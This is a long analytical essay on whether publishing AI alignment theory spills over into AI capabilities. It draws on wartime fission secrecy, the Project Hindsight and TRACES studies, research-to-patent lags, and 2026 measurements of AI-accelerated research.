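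In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to set up a more general system. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest among a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the system covered all American research on fission. Ernest Lawrence, whose laboratory was among the most productive, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

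Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that winter and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but according to a book review in Inference (2021), the details remained unpublished until after the war.

### Did secrecy steer Germany away from graphite?

Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen. A small difference in absorption can decide whether the reactor works. If 42 of every 100 neutrons cause another fission and *ν* is 2.5, *k* is 1.05. If the graphite absorbs four of those 42, *k* falls to 0.95 and the reaction dies out.

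In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, then asked him to keep it secret, and he did.

In Germany, Walter Bothe was measuring the same thing. *An Early History of Heavy Water* says that in 1940 he tested the purest carbon he could get, from Siemens, and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), he put the diffusion length, roughly how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them, at about 35 centimetres instead of the correct 50. All else equal, absorption varies with the inverse square of that length, so the graphite seemed to absorb about twice as much as it should. The German programme came to depend on heavy water from Norway and never got enough.

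Weart writes that if Fermi had published his figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". For that to happen, German physicists would have had to notice the paper, trust it over Bothe's measurement, conclude that his graphite was impure and obtain purer graphite. They would probably have noticed an article by Fermi. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published good data on graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and that the countries that needed the data do not seem to have noticed.

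Obtaining better graphite may have been the hardest step. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that Bothe was right to judge the available graphite impractical, contrary to the usual story that experimental mistakes misled him. Both the Germans and the Americans were using wrong figures for how carbon scatters and absorbs neutrons, but the Americans could make graphite from very pure petroleum coke. According to EPJ, which published the study, German manufacturers started from coal, which left more boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the graphite.

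Physicists have disagreed about whether a reactor could have run on Bothe's graphite. If *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* is right, Fermi's figure would have given the Germans a reason to look for purer graphite but no easy way to make it. They would then have needed to build large reactors and extract plutonium during the war. The secrecy may have kept Germany from pursuing a possible way to build a bomb, but it probably wasn't the main reason Germany failed to build one. It may also have hurt the Allies, because the British too had wrongly dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them.

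### What the silence revealed

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

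Soviet scientists already knew the basic physics. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had told the government that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible, citing mostly foreign research. Flerov could add that other countries seemed to think a bomb was worth hiding. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Since Soviet spies were supplying much more detail, we can't tell how much difference his letter made.

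In 1945 the Americans also revealed information by leaving something out. The first edition of the Smyth Report, their official account of the project, included a sentence on reactor poisoning, a build-up of neutron-absorbing material. They removed the sentence from the second edition. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the problem must be important.

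### Why anyone could foresee it

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Katja Grace's study of whether Szilard had foreseen the danger and what his efforts might teach people preparing for advanced AI. MIRI later chose to keep much of its own research secret. Szilard's example is encouraging for people trying to prepare, but he was not the only one making predictions. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote about the explosive energy in atoms, and H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. With so many forecasts over thirty years, somebody was likely to look prescient. Szilard added a mechanism that an experiment could test.

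Until the discovery of fission identified the element, even he could not say when the bomb would come, or whether it would. From January 1939 forecasting was much easier. Physicists could name the mechanism, knew from the masses of nuclei how much energy each fission released, and needed one measurement to learn whether a chain reaction was plausible. Many of the remaining steps were problems that physicists and engineers could at least describe. The first bomb was ready six and a half years later, though that speed also depended on a war and an enormous budget. There was much less time for secrecy, since the French published their neutron count only about three months after the news of fission reached America.

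Few theoretical results come with a quantity like *k*, which researchers can calculate in advance and compare with a known threshold to predict whether an application will work.

Secrecy was also unusually practical in 1940. Only a few laboratories could do the important experiments, and nearly all the important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Even so, Breit's system came more than a year after Szilard first asked for one, and only the fall of France overcame the remaining objections.

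## The dispute over the linear model of innovation

According to the linear model of innovation, technology usually starts with basic research, moves through applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion (Godin, 2006, *The Linear Model of Innovation*). Basic research aims at understanding, applied research aims to solve a particular problem, and development turns the solution into something people can make and sell. For example, number theory came long before RSA, and physicists discovered fission before anyone could design a bomb.

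If the linear model is right, some current alignment theory will become part of later AI technology, but a forecaster can't tell which part, by what route or when. Critics of the model think engineers often build a technology before scientists explain it, or that the two groups constantly exchange problems and ideas. In the 1960s, two American government agencies funded studies of where new technology had come from, and the results were nearly opposite.

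### Where the model came from

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, published *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush argued that new products and processes rest on principles discovered through basic research, so the federal government should pay for it. He thought that some fraction of this research was statistically certain to lead to very useful discoveries, but that nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation. His view implies that some alignment theory will almost certainly speed up AI capabilities, but that nobody can accurately predict whether a particular theorem will.

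Many writers treat Bush's report as the origin of the linear model, though Backhouse and Maas note that historians have examined whether he affirmed it. Godin argues that three groups built the model in stages. Natural scientists linked applied research to basic research, industrialists and business-school researchers added development, and economists added production and diffusion. One of these economists, W. Rupert Maclaurin of MIT, analysed innovation as a series of steps in the 1940s and 1950s. Godin thinks official statistics are one of the main reasons the model survived its critics. Governments still count spending on basic research, applied research and development separately.

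The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg was one of those critics. "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead," he wrote in a 1991 paper excerpted in the blog post *Quotation of the Day 3873* (2022). The historian David Edgerton doubts that scholars ever believed in it. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, he writes that no academic "would be seen dead advocating" the model, although the same assumption runs through their histories of technology. *Linear model of innovation* quotes a similar view, that people attacked the model far more strongly than anyone had upheld it and that clear statements of it are hard to find.

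Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes an early annual report of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency Congress created in 1950 to fund basic research. The report set out the same order of stages and held that none of them could succeed without the one before it. The NSF had an obvious interest in saying so, and Edgerton may still be right about academics. If he is, the critics have mostly refuted a strict version that few people defended. Researchers who worry about spillover need only a weaker claim, that some theory eventually helps engineers do things sooner than they otherwise would.

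### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology. In 1965 it expanded Project Hindsight, a study of how much this research had improved its weapons and what had made some of it useful. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers looked in each system for technology that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the designers where it came from and traced it from person to person back to whoever had the original idea.

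The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first showed it was feasible. In one event, dated October 1957, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory found how to calculate a satellite's orbit from a single pass overhead by measuring how the frequency of its radio signal changed as it moved. The teams documented 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two to three times as many.

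They classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Nearly all the science was directed research, meaning work on a problem that somebody had set. Undirected research, done only to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.2 percent, or one or two of the 710 events. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and the longer list of events included about 90 percent of the shorter one, so the results probably did not depend much on who traced the events.

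If AI develops as these weapons did, alignment theory should rarely help capabilities directly. In 61 percent of the events, people were working towards a particular system. Their counterparts in AI would be engineers trying to improve particular models, and alignment work that solved those engineers' problems would help capabilities more often than general theory would.

The report's teams worked backwards partly because scientists were rarely aware of many of the eventual uses of their work. Their colleagues could be poor judges too. In a sample of important contributions by people who were not recognised experts, the researchers' peers knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the researchers had to find new funding elsewhere. At least four ideas that met such resistance later became dominant technologies.

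Even the designers of a weapon could not list the research they would need. The Army began developing its Lance missile after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, yet about 41 percent of the events that the Project Hindsight team traced for Lance came after development had started. Sherwin and Isenson, summarizing the project in *Science*, compared new systems with ones in use 10 to 20 years earlier. Only 10 percent of the innovations in the new systems had existed when engineers designed the old ones. A forecaster at that time could have examined every existing result and still missed the other 90 percent.

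### TRACES

Many scientists disliked Hindsight's conclusions. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 news report from the American Institute of Physics, says that federal officials thought Hindsight had little direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general and were considering a similar study of basic research. In 1968 the NSF published TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), which it had commissioned from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology.

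The researchers chose five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronic components) and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them. They traced each one back about fifty years and identified about 340 key events. About 70 percent of these were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without regard to an application. Another 20 percent were research towards a practical goal, and 10 percent were development and application.

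The non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and researchers had completed about 90 percent of it ten years before. If alignment theory follows the same pattern, much of its spillover will come decades after publication. With so long a lag, capabilities could arrive only slightly sooner than they would have without the theory, even if engineers eventually used a great deal of it.

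### Why the two studies disagree

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapon systems and other military equipment | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| Period covered | 1945 to 1963 | About 50 years before each innovation |
| What the researchers counted | Advances over an earlier system | Key events in the innovation's whole history |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from research with no application in mind | 0.2 percent | About 70 percent |

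The period covered probably matters most. In Hindsight's data, directed science typically took nine years to reach a weapon, while undirected science could take 20 years or more. But the study covered only 18 years, so undirected science had to reach a weapon unusually quickly to be counted at all. The final report warns against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, and says that over 50 years or more this value has been immense.

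Suppose an innovation of 1965 depended on ten pieces of undirected research from the 1930s and twenty pieces of directed research from the 1950s. Someone who counts accurately but looks back only to 1945 finds the twenty directed pieces and concludes that undirected research contributed nothing. An equally accurate count back to 1915 includes all thirty and puts undirected research's share at 33 percent.

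Hindsight compared new weapons with earlier systems, so it also excluded anything they had in common. Newton's laws didn't count, for example, because both generations of missile depended on them. According to the report, uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Ohm's law would far outnumber the 710 recent events.

The choice of cases widened the gap between the results. Two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientific research, so it is unsurprising that scientists contributed heavily to them, whereas one would expect a howitzer to draw on less recent science.

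The boundary between directed and undirected research made less difference. Hindsight's staff classified all eight events in the history of the transistor as directed because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which the staff considered "applications oriented". Reclassifying all eight as undirected would raise the undirected share from 0.2 percent to only about 1.3 percent. Giving every event equal weight matters more, since the transistor affected far more equipment than a small improvement to one torpedo. According to the report, when basic research did find a use in weapons, its value was comparatively great. Spillover from alignment theory could follow the same pattern, with few uses but some very large ones.

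Both studies started from technologies that worked, so the 70 percent in TRACES is not the chance that a piece of non-mission research finds a use. Neither study measured how much later an innovation would have arrived without one of the events that led to it.

Counting events also misses the knowledge and skills that people take from one job to another. Hindsight argued that undirected research had contributed more by training scientists and engineers, who later did the directed work, than through direct use in weapons. It also found that ideas moved into technology largely through personal contact. Chalmers Sherwin, who had started the project, told AIP in 1967 that it showed "a broad lack of coupling" between basic and applied research. Alignment theorists who work in the same building as a company's engineers, or later join them, may therefore cause more spillover than theorists who publish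 the same results from a university, and a historian who traced only papers would miss much of it.

### When practice comes first

Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) argues that linear accounts misrepresent what causes innovation. In their chain-linked model, the main sequence begins with a potential market and continues through invention or initial design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and distribution. Difficulties at any stage can send people back to an earlier one. Research runs alongside the whole sequence. Engineers who meet a problem first look for an answer in existing knowledge, and turn to new research only if they don't find one. New science can also lead straight to an invention, but Kline and Rosenberg considered this rare.

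RSA fits their model well. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had a precisely defined problem, went looking for a solution and found much of what they needed in very old mathematics. Fission is closer to the rare case, because the discovery itself gave physicists the idea of a bomb.

The chain-linked model implies that a result in alignment theory may sit unused, and seem harmless, until engineers meet a problem it can solve. If large training runs began to fail in a way nobody understood, a neglected theorem that explained the failure could suddenly become valuable. A forecaster would therefore need to study the developers' problems as closely as the theory.

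Some historians give practice an even larger role. In *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology*, Klein (2015) quotes Joel Mokyr, who summarized Rosenberg's work as showing that technology provides science with its instruments and "much of its agenda". Rosenberg noted that engineers sometimes did what scientists had declared impossible. Edgerton (2008) points out that industrial firms pioneered the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and semiconductors, and universities followed. If AI develops this way, theorists will mostly explain methods that already work, and spillover from theory should be rare.

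Explaining an existing method can still improve it. Hindsight describes "mop-up" research on technologies that engineers were already using without fully understanding them. Difficulties in extracting information from radar signals led researchers to develop filter theory, which made much better radars possible. Noisy propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and engineers used the results to design quieter torpedoes. Theorists who study why trained networks perform well on new data are likewise trying to explain a technology already in use. So even if practice usually comes before theory, theory about systems that people already use is more likely to spill over into capabilities than theory about idealised reasoners.

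### Research aimed at both understanding and use

The political scientist Donald Stokes thought Bush was wrong to treat basic and applied research as opposites. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, he asks separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind.

| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
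| Does not seek it | Careful observation of particular things, such as birdwatchers' records | Thomas Edison's inventions |

Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems such as spoiled drinks and disease. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* stresses that Stokes was trying to refute the idea that knowledge flows only from basic research to applied, and did not rank research like Pasteur's above Bohr's or Edison's. A LessWrong post also titled *Pasteur's Quadrant* adds that the researchers who invented the transistor moved rapidly back and forth between basic and applied work. Hindsight's staff had to classify those eight events as either basic or applied, even though the researchers kept moving between the two.

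Nearly all alignment theory belongs with Pasteur's work, since theorists want both to understand something and to make AI safe. But spillover into capabilities is a use they don't intend, so predicting it also requires asking whether their practical problem resembles the capabilities engineer's. A theorist who studies how training selects among possible solutions, hoping to prevent bad goals, is investigating the same process that an engineer wants to make cheaper. Another theorist, who proves that two programs will cooperate after reading each other's code, also has a use in mind, but it has little to do with how developers train models today.

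If theory and practice advance each other, spillover should be most common where alignment theorists work on the same problems as engineers. Alignment theory is also most likely to make current systems safer when it addresses those problems. A rule that discouraged publication wherever spillover looked likely would therefore hold back some of the most useful alignment research.

### A more modest linear model

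Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo wrote *In defence of the linear model* (2010) in response to the habit of dismissing the model as simplistic or plainly wrong. They accept some of the criticisms but argue that many others rest on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions. For example, one can reject the claim that influence runs only from science to technology and still think that much technology would be impossible without earlier science. Works in Progress takes a similar position. It describes far more interaction between scientists and inventors than a naive linear model would suggest, but still regards science as the foundation for invention, and gives the electric power industry as an example.

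In this modest form, the model allows that alignment theory with no present use could become important decades later, even if engineers solve most of their problems without it. It conflicts with Stokes's approach only if it keeps Bush's view that nobody can tell which results will matter. Bush's view implies that theorems about idealised reasoners should eventually help capabilities about as often as results about trained networks, whereas the latter should help more often if working on practical problems makes spillover more likely.

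Historians could test this by counting, but a count made today would be misleading because most alignment theory is less than fifteen years old. Theory about existing systems can reach engineers quickly, but more abstract theory may take decades. The abstract results would seem to contribute little to capabilities even if many later turned out to be useful, much as undirected science seemed to contribute little in Hindsight's 18 years of data.

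## How long research takes to reach use, and whether AI shortens the wait

Project Hindsight traced 710 events over 18 years. Economists can now follow millions of papers over several decades through the references in patents. In the largest study of this kind, research that reached a patent usually did so within about twenty years. Those patents all predate AI systems that can do research, and AI may now be shortening some parts of the wait much more than others.

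### From paper to patent

*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) connected 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. A patent has to cite "prior art", the earlier work the invention builds on. Most prior art is older patents, but some is research papers, which in turn cite older papers. The citation distance between a paper and a patent is the smallest number of citation steps that link them.

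The calculation starts from the patents and works backwards. Any paper that a patent cites is at distance 1. Any other paper that a distance-1 paper cites is at distance 2, and so on until no new papers turn up. Patents also have a distance, counted from the nearest paper. Here is an invented example with three papers and two patents.

| Document | What it cites | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A (1985), a theorem | Nothing in this example | 3 |
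| Paper B (1993), a simpler proof | Paper A | 2 |
| Paper C (2000), an algorithm | Paper B | 1 |
| Patent X (2006), a device that runs the algorithm | Paper C | 1 |
| Patent Y (2010), an improved device | Patent X | 2 |

If a third patent cited paper B directly, paper B would move to distance 1 and paper A to distance 2.

Of the papers cited at least once, about 80 percent connected to a later patent, and 61 percent of the patents connected back to a paper. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Ramberg, 2017) reports that Jones had not expected so many. Mathematics was the field farthest from patents, with a mean distance of 4.97, so about four other papers typically stand between a mathematical result and the nearest patent. Computer science was much closer, and patents directly cited 42 percent of the computer science papers that connected to any patent.

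The delay grows with distance. It averaged 6.7 years for papers at distance 1 and about 20 years at distance 6, or a little under three years for each extra step. If the growth is even, the delay for a typical mathematics paper is about 17 years.

Alignment theory could fall near either end of this range. A theorem about idealised reasoners resembles mathematics, while an estimator for studying trained networks resembles computer science. Choosing one field over the other as the comparison changes the expected delay by about ten years.

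Ramberg adds that researchers at universities and nonprofits wrote nearly 80 percent of the papers that patents cited directly, while most of the patents came from firms. So in most cases, someone at a company had to notice work done elsewhere.

### What a citation does not prove

A long chain of citations is weak evidence that an inventor needed the paper at the far end. Suppose that patents cite 1 percent of all papers, and that 1,000 later papers trace back to one theorem through citations. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of being cited in a patent, the chance that at least one is cited is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. Patent citations to papers on the same subject are not independent, but the 80 percent figure still partly reflects how densely researchers cite each other.

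Direct citations are also an unreliable sign that an invention relied on research, because their main purpose is to mark out what the patent legally covers. Arts and Melluso's *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* collects several surveys of inventors, which found that roughly 50 to 70 percent of the papers cited in patents had not been important to the invention. They also found that 30 to 65 percent of patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no papers.

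Arts and Melluso tried to get around this by searching 7.7 million patents for phrases that were new when they appeared in the scientific literature, such as "monoclonal antibody". They found that 22 percent of the patents cited a paper, but 96 percent reused at least one phrase that had first appeared in a paper. The reused ideas averaged 46 years old, compared with 10 years for the cited papers. Measuring lags by citations therefore misses many older ideas that inventors no longer credit.

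The 46-year average includes later uses of an idea, so it doesn't measure the wait for a first use. A patent filed today for a new bottle that mentions polypropylene adds a very old idea to the average, although manufacturers have used the plastic since the 1950s. The method also shows ideas moving from patents to papers, contrary to the linear model. Of the phrases that occur in both, 43 percent appeared in a patent first.

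Patents would be an especially poor record of spillover from alignment theory. Developers may keep their uses of the theory secret, and alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums, which databases of journal articles leave out. A citation can show when a developer used a result, but not how much time the result saved.

### Other estimates

Edwin Mansfield came closer to measuring the time gained. In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), he asked executives at 76 large American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. They said about 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes would have come much later or not at all without academic research from the previous 15 years. The average lag from research to introduction was about seven years. But executives may not know what their engineers relied on, and the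 15-year limit excluded research that took longer to reach use, much as Hindsight's 18-year window did.

In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), James Adams estimated the delay from industry-level data rather than by tracing individual results. He counted the papers in each scientific field, gave more weight to fields in which an industry employed many scientists, and looked for the delay at which this stock of knowledge best matched the industry's productivity growth. The best match was about 20 years, or about 30 for knowledge that came through other industries. His lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a new product raises an industry's productivity only after many firms have adopted it.

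*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of how long medical research takes to reach patients. The estimates centred on about 17 years, but the studies used different start and end points, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Medical lags also include years of clinical trials, whereas an engineer who reads about a better optimizer can try it on a small model the same afternoon.

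Averages obscure the longest delays. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that other researchers had ignored for decades and then suddenly cited. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. For every year in between, they subtracted the paper's actual citations from the line's value and divided the difference by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The paper's score is the sum of these results. A paper with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 citations in successive years scores 0, while one with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20 scores 5 + 10 + 15 = 30.

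They found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One of the highest scores belongs to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, which chemists began to cite heavily around 2007. Physicists had recently isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and the recipe offered a cheap way to make it. Another high score belongs to a 1901 paper in which Karl Pearson introduced what statisticians now call principal component analysis. Its citations rose around 2002, but people had already been using the method for decades without citing Pearson, so a late rise in citations does not always mean that the work went unused until then.

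### Why these averages cannot date a new result

Nearly all these lags are averages over results that somebody eventually used. Suppose mathematicians publish 100 theorems in 2000. Engineers use 10 of them by 2010, after an average of 5 years, and another 10 by 2050, after an average of 30 years. Nobody uses the other 80. A historian studying the used theorems would report an average lag of 5 years in 2010 and 17.5 years in 2050. A new theorem will most likely never be used, so neither figure is its expected wait.

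A forecaster needs to know how many results were still unused at the start of each period and how many of those were put to use during it. In the example, a new theorem has a 10 percent chance of use in its first decade. If it is still unused in 2010, its chance over the next forty years is 10 in 90, or about 11 percent. The averages of 5 and 17.5 years don't show either of these chances.

The 6.7-year delay at distance 1 has the same problem. A forecaster would need to know already that a patent will cite a new paper directly before applying the delay to it, and that is most of what the forecast is meant to predict.

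Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis avoided the problem by starting from the research. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), they followed 101 papers, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that explicitly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, about twenty years later, 27 of the ideas had reached a published randomised trial, five (5 percent) had been licensed for clinical use, and doctors were using one widely. Ahmadpoor and Jones's figure of 80 percent is higher mostly because they counted chains of citations, which are much easier to achieve than a licensed drug.

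A similar count for alignment theory would have to include the forum posts, but it would give a forecaster a much better starting point than any of the averages.

### Three parts of the lag

A result can go unused for up to three reasons: nobody who could use it has noticed it, something else it depends on doesn't exist yet, or engineers need more time to make it work. Number theory waited mainly for the second reason. Pearson's method needed people with large tables of data and machines to process them. Engineers could have tested Gallager's codes in the 1960s, but they mostly didn't look at them.

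The earlier formula for the time gained assumed that engineers noticed a result at once and needed no time to develop it. If *N* is the year in which a potential user notices the result, *E* the year in which the last enabling piece arrives, and *D* the number of years needed to make the result work, then

first use = max(*N*, *E*) + *D*

Speeding up one part can make a large difference or none at all. The following table compares two theorems published in 2016.

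| | Theorem waiting for a chip | Overlooked theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 2020 | 2036 |
| Last enabling piece arrives | 2026 | 2016 |
| Time to make it work | 4 years | 4 years |
| First use | 2030 | 2040 |
| First use if noticing takes half as long | 2030 | 2030 |
| First use if making it work takes half as long | 2028 | 2038 |

An AI system that reads all published research would bring the overlooked theorem into use ten years sooner, but it would not shorten the wait for the theorem that can't be used until a suitable chip exists.

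### Noticing

AI should help most with noticing that existing research is useful. An engineer can describe a problem in plain words and ask a language model whether anyone has already proved something relevant. The model can read old theses, forum posts and papers from fields whose vocabulary the engineer doesn't know. If alignment theorists have been relying on few engineers reading their work, that protection will probably weaken.

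The case of Gallager's codes suggests a limit on how much AI can shorten the wait. A model trained on the papers of the time might have repeated engineers' apparent assumption that a rival design was better. But engineers could also have used the model to test that assumption, which would have taken a few hours of computing.

AI can also reach a known result without finding the original paper. OpenAI's case studies of GPT-5, a model it released in 2025, include independent rediscoveries of known results at the frontier of research. OpenAI chose these cases as illustrations and warned that GPT-5, which is much weaker than current models, could invent citations and plausible-looking proofs.

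Rediscovery reduces the time gained by publishing. If other people would have needed ten more years to find a result, but an AI system would have found it for them in two, publishing it gains at most two years. So AI can make spillover faster and more common while making each theorist less responsible for it.

### Making it work

The best evidence about development comes from AI companies' own research, which is also where spillover into capabilities would happen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) finish the work researchers give them. EconoTimes reports the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

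| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are successes without human help. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could come from choosing tasks better. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

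Agents now do well at many of the tasks involved in turning a theorem into a better training method, such as writing a first version, running it on small models and finding out why it crashed. The work also includes deciding whether the idea deserves a large run. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

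Such bottlenecks limit how much is gained by speeding up the rest of the work. A LessWrong discussion of a 2026 analysis by Kwa describes a researcher who spends half the time coding. If the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding will at most double the output. Similarly, suppose a theorem needs four years of development and agents do half of that work ten times as fast. The total falls to 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 years, and making the agents a hundred times as fast would save only a little over two more months.

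Measurements of whole companies suggest a speedup of about that size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If every part of the lag shrank by the same factor, the 6.7 years between a paper and the patent that cites it would fall to about 3.5.

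That is probably too simple, because METR ran no controlled experiment and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it can judge spillover well enough to act on it, at least for its own methods. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

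Agents seem to be weakest at judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion, which its researchers call tentative, from a small sample. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report complained about agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights into pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to that model, which is one of the company's leading ones. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

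Checking can also become slow when results arrive quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs also came in a formal language that a computer can check, which removes most of the work of checking them. An engineer who uses a theorem in training gets a further check from the training run.

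### Waiting for enabling pieces

Whether AI shortens this part depends on what is missing. Faster research will sooner supply a second idea or new software that a theorem needs, but if the theorem needs far more computing power, its use has to wait for factories and power stations. In its September report, OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

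AI should therefore bring overlooked results, and results that need ordinary engineering, into use quickly. More of the results still waiting will then be theory that depends on hardware or on a question nobody has thought to ask. Lags from the patent records of 1976 to 2015 probably overestimate the wait for theory about neural networks, but they may still be about right for theory that needs a new kind of machine.

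### Does AI help with theory favour safety?

In 2026 alignment researchers disagreed about whether AI that is good at mathematics would help safety more than capabilities. The optimists expected that by early 2027 AI would prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than nearly any human expert. They also thought AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. If so, people's ability to prove things about AI systems would, for a time, grow faster than the systems' ability to improve themselves. Proofs would be most valuable if alignment turned out to be hard, because methods that merely seem to work would then be least trustworthy.

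Sceptics asked which theory would help safety more than capabilities. One answer was that theory has contributed little to neural networks in twenty years, with maximal update parametrization, a theory-based way to set up the training of large networks, as a rare exception. Engineers can try many things and keep whatever works, but a safety method may have to work the first time. Safety researchers therefore need theory more and should gain more when it becomes easier to produce.

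Others replied that these theories haven't improved capabilities so far but still could. A complete understanding of singular learning theory might lead to an optimizer that quickly guides a network to good solutions. Computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to remember to predict what comes next, might reveal an operation that a model can't perform, and engineers could then build a model that can.

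Theory's poor record is weaker evidence than it looks, because theory used to take so long. If an analysis takes a specialist a year and an experiment takes an afternoon, engineers will run the experiment. They might choose differently once an AI agent can do the analysis in an hour. The argument that safety needs theory more than capabilities work does still has some force, but it is about who would benefit most from faster theory. Engineers could benefit less than safety researchers and still speed up capabilities a great deal.

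A different objection is that the bottleneck in alignment is turning vague questions into mathematics, not proving theorems. A computer can check a proof that a network's output stays below 1 for every input in a certain range. But before anyone can prove that a model is honest, someone has to define honesty in terms of the model's inputs, outputs or weights, and if the definition is bad, the proof is worthless. On this view, most of the work is done once a problem has been stated precisely, and there are hardly any precise problems today whose solutions would help much with alignment.

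The history of public-key cryptography supports the objection. Ellis needed only minutes for his proof once he had asked the right question, so a perfect theorem prover in 1960 would not have helped until somebody asked it. METR's tests also support the objection, since models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

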